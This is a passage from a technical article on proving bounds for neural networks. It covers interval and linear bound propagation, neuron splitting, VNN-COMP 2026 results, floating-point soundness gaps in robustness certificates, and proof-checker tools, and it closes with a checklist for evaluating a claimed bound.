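| 6 | 1 | 220,331 s | 47 s |
| 9 | 1 | 116,442 s | 15,639 s |

ReluVal took about four hours on property 1, instead of more than five days. Wang and colleagues report an average speed-up of 200 times, but the gain ranged from almost nothing on property 2 to more than 24,000 times on one of their own properties. ReluVal also checked many pieces at once on several processor cores.

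ReluVal also found counterexamples for all 40 problems in a set where each had one, while a standard attack started from 50 random points found them for 24. In another test, only the distance varied, from 400 to 10,000. ReluVal proved that the network gave the required instruction up to a distance of about 6,402 and found violations beyond that.

Most of the speedup came from the linear formulas, which Wang and colleagues credit with cutting the running time by 99.99%. Choosing inputs by smear value saved up to 96%, and the monotonicity test saved about 17%.

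ReluVal did less well on images. On a digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 512 neurons, it proved robustness for 956 of 1,000 images when each pixel could change by 1, and for 721 when it could change by 2. The share soon fell towards zero as the allowed change grew.

Later verifiers run on GPUs and keep two sloping lines at an unstable neuron, where ReluVal often kept only constants. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools now combine linear bound propagation with splitting. The competition still includes ACAS Xu but allows only 116 seconds for each property on each network, whereas ReluVal needed almost an hour per network for property 2.

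### Derivatives of a network

A ReLU has slope 0 when its input is negative and slope 1 when it is positive. ReluVal therefore assigns each neuron the slope 0, 1 or, if it is unstable, the interval [0, 1]. It starts from the weights of the last layer and works back to the inputs, multiplying by these slopes and by each layer's weights. The result is an enclosure of the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. (A ReLU has no derivative at 0, but along any straight line the network's graph consists of straight segments, so its average slope still lies in the enclosure.)

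The small network from LeanCert adds ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(x + y) for x and y in [0.4, 0.6]. Plain intervals gave an upper bound of 1.4, while the true maximum is 1.2. Linear bound propagation lowers the bound to 1.3. It bounds the unstable neuron, ReLU(x − y), above by the line 0.5(x − y) + 0.1, so the output is at most 1.5x + 0.5y + 0.1, which is largest at x = y = 0.6.

The derivative with respect to x lies in [0, 1] + 1 = [1, 2], and the derivative with respect to y lies in −[0, 1] + 1 = [0, 1]. Neither is negative, so the minimum is at (0.4, 0.4) and the maximum is at (0.6, 0.6), which gives the exact range without splitting. If this holds for only one input, the program still has one fewer input to split.

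But the derivative calculation multiplies intervals layer by layer, so it also has a dependency problem. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], the calculation gives the slope [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], and the mean value form at 0 gives an output of [−1, 1]. If we split the input interval at 0, the slope is 0 − 0 on the left and 1 − 1 on the right, so the bound is exact.

| Bounds for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) | On [−1, 1] | On [−1, 0] | On [0, 1] |
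|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [−1, 1] | 0 | [−1, 1] |
| ReluVal's linear formulas | [−1, 1] | 0 | 0 |
| Mean value form | [−1, 1] | 0 | 0 |
| Linear bounds with α = 0.5 | [−0.5, 0.5] | 0 | 0 |

A coarser approach summarises all the derivatives in one number, a Lipschitz constant K. Moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most Kd. If the correct score exceeds another by m, and K is a Lipschitz constant for the difference between them, no input change smaller than m/K can reverse their order.

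The simplest way to find a valid K is to multiply the constants of the layers. An affine layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector, and ReLU's is 1. A rotation preserves length, so eight rotations give K = 1, with no wrapping. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), however, the two affine layers each have the constant √2, so K = 2, although the output is always 0. On [−1, 1], this gives the bound [−2, 2].

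This product is valid for all inputs. A local Lipschitz constant has to hold only on the box, so it can be much smaller. It can be computed from the Jacobian enclosure, which leaves out every neuron that is inactive throughout the box. In the same example, the local constant is 0 on each half of the input.

These constants usually refer to ordinary straight-line distance, which suits balls better than boxes. If each of 784 pixels changes by ε, the image moves a distance of √784 ε = 28ε. The guarantee therefore has to cover a ball of radius 28ε, which is much larger than the box.

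Training can also reduce K. Le and colleagues added a penalty for large K when they trained their largest network for reconstructing images from radio signals, and K fell from 215.6 to 25.5. The proved bound on the average pixel error fell from more than 1, which is useless because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, to 0.08.

### Cutting inputs or fixing neurons

Verifiers can split a problem in two ways. Input splitting divides the input box, as ordinary bisection does. Neuron splitting takes an unstable ReLU and treats the inputs that make it active separately from those that make it inactive.

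Input splitting suits control networks such as ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. It is impractical as a general method for images, because halving the range of each of 784 pixels once would make 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶.

Splitting neurons can work better than splitting the input box, even with two inputs. In LeanCert's network, the input to the unstable neuron ReLU(x − y) changes sign along the diagonal x = y. However often we cut the square into smaller squares, the diagonal still passes through some of them. On a small square of width w at the top corner, linear bounds give an upper bound of 1.2 + w/2, which approaches the true maximum of 1.2 but never reaches it. Splitting the neuron gives the exact range in one step. If the neuron is active, the output is (x − y) + (x + y) = 2x, and if it is inactive, the output is x + y. Both have the range [0.8, 1.2] on the whole square.

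That example is unusually simple because the linear formulas give exact bounds without the condition that separates the two cases. In general, they need that condition to give exact bounds. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop* that basic linear bound propagation cannot use such conditions, so splitting a neuron may not tighten the bounds.

Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x − y), with x and y in [0, 1]. When x ≥ y, its output is x − y, which is never negative. But the minimum of x − y over the whole square is −1, because the square also includes points with x < y.

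The β-CROWN method fixes this by building the condition into the formula. Since x − y ≥ 0 in this case, subtracting β(x − y) for any β ≥ 0 never raises the result. So (1 − β)(x − y) is still a valid lower bound, and with β = 1 it is exactly 0. The program adjusts β and the slopes α together by gradient descent. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that it can do this for thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU, without solving a separate optimisation problem for each.

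Verifiers commonly choose what to split by quickly estimating how much each possible split would improve the final bound and taking the best. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) scores inputs and neurons together, for networks that use polynomials instead of ReLU as activation functions. It can also split several neurons at once. It picks a narrow central range for each neuron and separates the cases where the first neuron is below or above its range. Within the remaining case, where the first neuron is inside its range, it does the same for the second neuron, and so on. For p neurons this makes at most 2p + 1 pieces, compared with 3ᵖ for all combinations of the three cases.

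### Complete, but exponential in the worst case

Neuron splitting is complete for ReLU networks. Once we know the sign of every neuron, the network is a linear function. The inputs that produce those signs form a region with flat sides, and linear programming finds the function's exact maximum there. With N unstable neurons there are at most 2ᴺ combinations of signs, so the search must end. Given exact arithmetic, it can prove a bound equal to the true maximum, which bisecting the inputs often cannot do.

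This argument depends on ReLU being piecewise linear. A smooth activation function such as the sigmoid stays curved however finely we split its input, so splitting reduces the error but may not eliminate it.

Each ACAS Xu network has only 300 hidden neurons, but that allows 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of signs. Verifiers normally examine a tiny fraction of these, since many neurons are stable and the program can use a good bound to settle a case before fixing every sign. In the worst case, however, every known method takes exponential time, because a ReLU network can encode a logical formula, just as a polynomial can.

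A formula can be encoded as a network whose inputs x₁, x₂, … lie in [0, 1], with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. The clause "v₁ or v₂ or not v₃" becomes the neuron ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Each input also adds a term x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The network's output is the sum of these terms, and it reaches 0 exactly when some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Proving that the output is always positive therefore means proving that no such choice exists. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built on a similar idea, with up to 100 variables. Their correct answers are known in advance, so they are used partly to check verifiers for mistakes.

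### Reusing work from earlier proofs

People often need a series of related proofs, for instance to find the largest ε for which an image is robust. Most verifiers start each proof from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses part of the work from earlier proofs.

Suppose the program has shown that no counterexample makes neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive, and records this combination as a conflict. If the next problem has the same network and output property but a smaller box, the conflict still holds, because any counterexample in the smaller box would also be one in the larger. So whenever the program assumes that neuron 1 is active, it can conclude that neuron 2 must be active too. A separate logical solver keeps track of these consequences.

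Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou, an existing verifier, which then ran up to 1.9 times as fast. Conflicts found in a large box can be reused only in smaller boxes inside it, because a conflict found in a small box may not hold when the box grows.

### Results from the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP gives each tool a network, a property and a time limit. The tool has to prove the property or produce a counterexample. In 2026, thirteen tools took part, and each set of related problems had a time budget, usually at most six hours.

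α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods described above, won the competition. It solved 3,164 problems in the main part, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Ladner and colleagues list 3,373 problems in that part, but their totals seem to include one more set of problems, so the solved share is about 93%.

| Tool | Main approach | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with splitting | 1,982 | 1,182 |
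| Vibecheck | Several kinds of bounds with splitting | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds without splitting | 544 | 1,007 |
| Agate | Plain intervals with input splitting | 254 | 0 |

The lower two rows give only a rough idea of how much each method adds, because SuperSimple and Agate attempted fewer sets of problems and a bug in Agate spoiled its counterexamples. Vibecheck came a close second. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, and the AI model did most of the work.

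The share of problems solved, 93%, depends heavily on which problems the organisers include, and some remain hard. For his contribution to the competition, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a certified training method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer.

These unanswered cases can affect which network appears more robust. On CIFAR-10 with an allowed change of 2/255, the verifier proved robustness for 66.04% of images with the smaller network and ran out of time on 6.58%. With a wider network, it proved robustness for 60.28% and ran out of time on 14.33%, so the wider network may actually be robust on more images.

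### Controllers in a feedback loop

Proofs are harder when a network controls a moving system, because each output affects the next input. Suppose we want to show that a vehicle always reaches its goal without entering a forbidden area. If the program encloses the vehicle's possible states in a box after every time step, wrapping makes the box wider and wider.

CLIPPER, the verifier by Akinwande and colleagues, starts with such boxes. Where they fail, it carries linear formulas across the time steps, so later states still depend on the same starting values. It can also split the set of possible states partway through a trajectory, not only at the start. In two tests with the same number of pieces, splitting midway made the volume of the final enclosure 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller.

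They tried it on 12 standard problems. Eight had properties that were true, and CLIPPER proved six of them. For the other four it computed enclosures of the possible states. These are its times, in seconds, on three of the properties it proved:

| Problem | State variables | Time steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 60.4 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 3,941.0 | 13.3 |
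| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | Unsupported | No proof |

OvertPoly is an earlier tool with a related approach. CORA was faster on the unicycle, probably because it stores sets of states in shapes that can rotate, unlike CLIPPER's boxes. No tool solved the quadrotor problem, which has 12 state variables, or the spacecraft docking problem, which has only four. All these results concern simplified models that advance in discrete time steps, so they do not directly prove anything about continuous motion.

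### Network size and memory

The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, for which the competition has 18 problems. The overall totals do not reveal how many of those 18 any tool solved. Several other large networks have very few inputs that can vary, which makes them much easier to split:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
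| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Image generators | Up to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |

Memory is one obstacle to bounding larger networks. To measure memory use, Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed linear bounds for a network with over a billion weights but only one hidden layer. The calculation needed about 27 gigabytes on one GPU, or about 13.5 gigabytes on each of two.

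In deeper networks, that division forced them to use the looser intermediate bounds described earlier. They therefore tried a second method, which stores half of the weights on each GPU and assembles one layer at a time. The bounds were identical to those from a single GPU, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% for wide networks.

With neuron splitting, though, the second method saved almost no memory. The adjustable slopes take up far more space than the weights, because the program needs different slopes for different subproblems. In one small digit classifier, the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future work should divide the slopes between GPUs.

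### The gap to language models

The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have fewer than 80,000 parameters, while large language models have billions, and the biggest have hundreds of billions or more. Research on larger models has begun. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, whose title describes it as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

Albool and Shoukry trained a smaller network with polynomial activation functions to imitate part of TinyBERT, a compact language model, and computed guaranteed bounds for the smaller network. They compared the two networks only by testing, so the guarantees do not extend to TinyBERT.

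VNN-COMP also has 1,080 problems about classifying sentences, such as recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only the small classifier, with 128 hidden neurons, that takes those numbers as input. Each input box is the smallest one that contains the numbers for a collection of rewordings of a sentence. A proof covers every point in the box, including many that match no sentence, but it does not apply to any rewording whose numbers fall outside it.

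## Whether the bound holds for the program that runs

The remedies for repeated variables all rely on algebra that is correct for real numbers, such as cancelling x − x to 0. A deployed network runs in floating point, which rounds the result of almost every operation. The program can therefore return values outside a bound that was correctly proved for the exact formula.

### When cancelling hides a value

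In exact arithmetic, (1 + x) − x equals 1 for every x, but a program that computes it in double precision, the usual 64-bit format, returns results from 0 to 2 for x in [0, 10¹⁶]. Near 10¹⁶, double precision can store only even whole numbers, so at x = 10¹⁶ the program rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 to 10¹⁶, and subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0. At x = 2⁵³ + 2, which is about 9 × 10¹⁵, the sum rounds up instead and the program returns 2.

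Plain interval arithmetic with outward rounding does better at x = 10¹⁶ if it evaluates the expression as written. The sum gives [10¹⁶, 10¹⁶ + 2] and the subtraction gives [0, 2], which contains both the exact answer and the computed one. But the expression as written repeats x, so its enclosure on the whole interval [0, 10¹⁶] is about [−10¹⁶, 10¹⁶], which is too wide to be useful.

The order of operations matters too. A verifier that computes (x − x) + 1 at x = 10¹⁶ gets exactly 1 and misses the program's 0. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that the interval bound contains the running program's result if the program always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order and precision. They also prove that if the program may add in any order, a verifier that follows a single order can miss a possible result. Linear bound propagation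 has the same weakness, because it still has to add numbers in some order at the end.

In a network, each neuron may add hundreds of products, and the software decides the order. Szász and colleagues showed how much can depend on this by adding hidden neurons to a classifier of handwritten digits. The extra neurons compute sums much like the one above and flip the network's predictions when the result differs from the usual one. These are the accuracies of one altered network, run with two software libraries:

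| Library and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

The weights are the same in all eight cases. On a GPU, processing ten images together instead of one at a time changed almost every prediction.

They then ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the first 100 test images. All of them detected the flaw in this network. All of them missed it in a second network, which misbehaves when the program uses a different precision from the verifier, and in a third, which responds to rarer orders of addition. (The third network behaved normally in all eight settings in the table, so that failure is so far only a possibility.)

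### False certificates in three number formats

An attacker designed those networks to fail. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) asked whether rounding also produces false guarantees for ordinary networks. The tool under test uses a Lipschitz constant L and certifies an image for distance ε if the correct score exceeds every other score by more than Lε. The tool is formally verified and calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no rounding errors. L usually overstates how fast the scores can change, so the extra margin might have been enough to cover the network's rounding errors.

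It was not. For each of three image classifiers, Murray started from test images, used an attack to cross into another class, and then searched along the line back towards the original image. This gave pairs of nearly identical inputs on either side of the boundary. The tool certified one input of each pair, although the running network put the other, within the certified distance, in a different class. The search stopped after 30 pairs per network. The distances depend on the number format:

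| Format | Bits | Certified distances with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 16 | About 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| float32 | 32 | About 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float64 | 64 | About 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The float32 counterexamples have little practical importance. People normally certify these networks at distances between 0.141 and 0.3, and at those distances an attack on the certified test images found no counterexample for any of the three networks.

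The result changes if someone tampers with the weights. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. As with (1 + x) − x, the change almost vanishes in exact arithmetic but leaves large rounding errors in float32. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the tool still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at distance 0.3, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates for a Fashion MNIST clothing classifier and 370 for a CIFAR-10 classifier (7.9% of its certified images).

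### Adding an error budget

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve this problem. Rounding can move a network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the running network has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray keeps the constant of the exact network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. The new check requires

computed margin at x > Lε + E₁ + E₂,

where the margin is the correct score minus another score, E₁ limits the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ limits it at every input within ε of x.

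The exact network's margin at x is at least the running network's computed margin minus E₁. Moving to a nearby input x′ lowers the exact margin by at most Lε. The computed margin at x′ is at least the exact margin there minus E₂, so it is still positive if the computed margin at x exceeds Lε + E₁ + E₂. For example, if the computed margin at x is 0.50 and Lε is 0.45, the old check passes. If rounding can shift the margin by 0.03 at each input, the new check requires a margin above 0.51, so it fails.

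To find E₁ and E₂, the program goes through the network layer by layer. The error limit after each layer is the previous limit times the most that the layer can amplify an error, plus a term for new rounding errors. This term grows with the size of the numbers in the layer, so adding a million to every neuron makes the limit very large. The formula holds for any order of addition, although the machine-checked proof covers only one order. The program also has to prove that no number becomes too large for the format.

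The new check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. It also certifies fewer images:

| Images | Exact-arithmetic check | With error budget | With budget and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

For the last column, the program also runs the network in float64, measures how far the float32 values differ, and uses those differences in place of some worst-case estimates. The large loss on CIFAR-10 is due more to the task than to the network's size. A network of the same design for handwritten characters lost only 1.16 percentage points. The norms of its inputs were about 35 times ε, compared with 207 times ε for CIFAR-10, and inputs with larger norms lead to larger rounding errors.

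Each image takes a few milliseconds. In float16, however, the budget is so large that the method certifies nothing.

### Rounding inside the verifier

A verifier also rounds its own calculations, which can make it report a false bound as proved even for the exact network. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, tested this on nine of the competition problems that encode logical formulas, whose correct answers are known. Three were small, three medium and three large, and each had a five-minute limit. They also switched off the attacks that verifiers usually try first, because an attack can find a counterexample before the proof method is used.

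| Verifier | Correct answers | False proofs | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, CPU | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | 2 | 0 | 7 |

A false proof here means the verifier declared a property proved although a counterexample exists. All the false proofs concern the same two small problems. In 2025, α,β-CROWN had answered all 100 problems in the set correctly with its competition settings, which include attacks and a different solver.

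Nine problems are too few to estimate how often such errors occur, and the test doesn't isolate rounding as the cause. PyRAT's CPU version rounds outward, while its GPU version uses PyTorch, which gives no control over the direction of rounding. Comparing the two is only suggestive, because the CPU version ran out of time on the two problems where the GPU version was wrong.

JET, Tsao and Talbot's own verifier, uses interval arithmetic with outward rounding throughout, on CPUs and GPUs, and also splits the input. Its intervals are much looser than linear bounds, which probably explains some of its seven timeouts. Outward rounding also takes extra time on some hardware. For example, PyRAT's CPU version has to keep switching the processor's rounding mode.

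JET rounds outward to keep the verifier's own rounding errors from invalidating a proof about the exact network. This rounding covers the deployed network only under the conditions on order and precision that Szász and colleagues identified. An error budget for the network solves a different problem, since it accounts for rounding errors in the deployed network itself.

### Having a proof assistant check the result

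A verifier such as α,β-CROWN is a large program, and proving all of its code correct would be very hard. An alternative is to have it output a certificate that a much smaller program can use to check the result. The code that searches for the certificate then doesn't have to be trusted, because the checker rejects a bad certificate.

LeanCert can prove bounds on formulas in Lean, such as exp(x) · cos(x) ≤ 3 for every x in [0, 1]. One part of the program searches for enclosures, another checks them, and a theorem guarantees that the bound holds if the check succeeds. In kernel mode, Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every Lean proof, also runs this check. The default mode runs a compiled version, which is faster but requires the user to trust Lean's compiler and runtime as well. As with the Rocq Interval library, the theorems proved in either mode are about real numbers and do not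 cover a floating-point program for the same formula.

For networks, Marabou can output certificates for its proofs. It splits neurons into cases until each case is a system of linear equations and inequalities with no solution. The certificate lists the splits and, for each case, a set of multipliers for combining the constraints into a contradiction. Suppose a case requires x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 0.6 and y ≥ 0.6. Adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 1.2, which contradicts the first. Checking the multipliers takes only multiplication and addition, even when finding them takes a long search.

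The original checker was an ordinary C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), some of the certificates for 113 proved properties were incorrect, although all the properties were true. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a new checker that uses exact arithmetic in the proof assistant Imandra. They proved that whenever it accepts a certificate, the constraints have no solution. On average it took 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as the original verification and checking. The user still has to trust Imandra and, because the theorem starts from the constraints, the translation of the network into them.

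*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lets users define a network once in Lean and use the same definition to run it, bound it and prove theorems about it. The definition can use real numbers, intervals or an exact model of float32 arithmetic. The float32 model is slow. One step in designing a controller took about 1,212 seconds with it, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. TorchLean can run on a GPU instead for speed, but the proofs don't cover the GPU code.

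On 30 digit-classification problems, TorchLean's linear bounds proved 6 properties and an external GPU program reported 13. George and colleagues count the external results as verified only after Lean recomputes them. Even the 6 proofs rely on Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, whose behaviour Lean's kernel can't check.

TorchLean can also import the pieces of a box that α,β-CROWN has split. According to TorchLean's *Verification Certificates*, Lean then checks that each piece lies inside the original box and that its stated lower bound exceeds the required threshold. Lean doesn't check how α,β-CROWN calculated that bound, and the listed checks don't require the pieces to cover the whole box. For example, [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1] would pass as pieces of [0, 1], although a counterexample might lie at 0.5. For other certificates, which contain linear bounds for every neuron, Lean recomputes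 each step.

| Tool | What an accepted result establishes | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| LeanCert, kernel mode | A bound on a real-number formula | Lean's kernel |
| LeanCert, default mode | The same bound | The kernel, compiler and runtime |
| Imandra checker | The constraints have no solution | Imandra and the translation of the network |
| TorchLean, recomputed bounds | A bound on the network as defined in Lean | The arithmetic used for the check, and any GPU code that runs the network |
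| TorchLean, imported pieces | The file is consistent | The imported bounds and the coverage of the box |
| Murray's certifier | Robustness in floating point | About 2,000 lines of Python |

Murray's entry needs some explanation. Rocq has checked the mathematics, but the program that applies it to a network is separate and unverified.

### A checklist for a claimed bound

1. Which function does the bound concern? It may be a formula, a file exported from the training software or the deployed program. George and colleagues warn that conversion between formats can change details such as the padding around an image, and a certificate for the wrong padding is still valid, but for a different network.

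2. Which inputs does it cover? If a robustness claim gives only a number ε, it matters whether ε limits each pixel separately or the straight-line distance, because the box is much larger than the ball.

3. Which arithmetic does it assume? A bound for real numbers needs an error budget before it applies to a floating-point program. A bound for floating point should state the format and which orders of addition it allows.

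4. Which parts has a machine checked? TorchLean's *Verification* suggests never using the word "verified" alone, but always naming the thing verified, such as an interval enclosure or an imported certificate. The remaining parts, including any compiler or GPU code, are assumptions.

5. How close do sampled values come to the bound? It is best to sample the deployed program. A large gap can mean a loose enclosure or a missed peak. A value outside the bound shows that the proof has an error or concerns a different computation.

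6. If the tool proved nothing, why not? Only a counterexample, not a timeout or a loose enclosure, refutes the bound, and it must also work in the deployed program. For Murray's CIFAR-10 network, the exact-arithmetic check certified 46.12% of the test images and attacks found counterexamples for at least 33.4%. The other 20.5% may or may not be robust.
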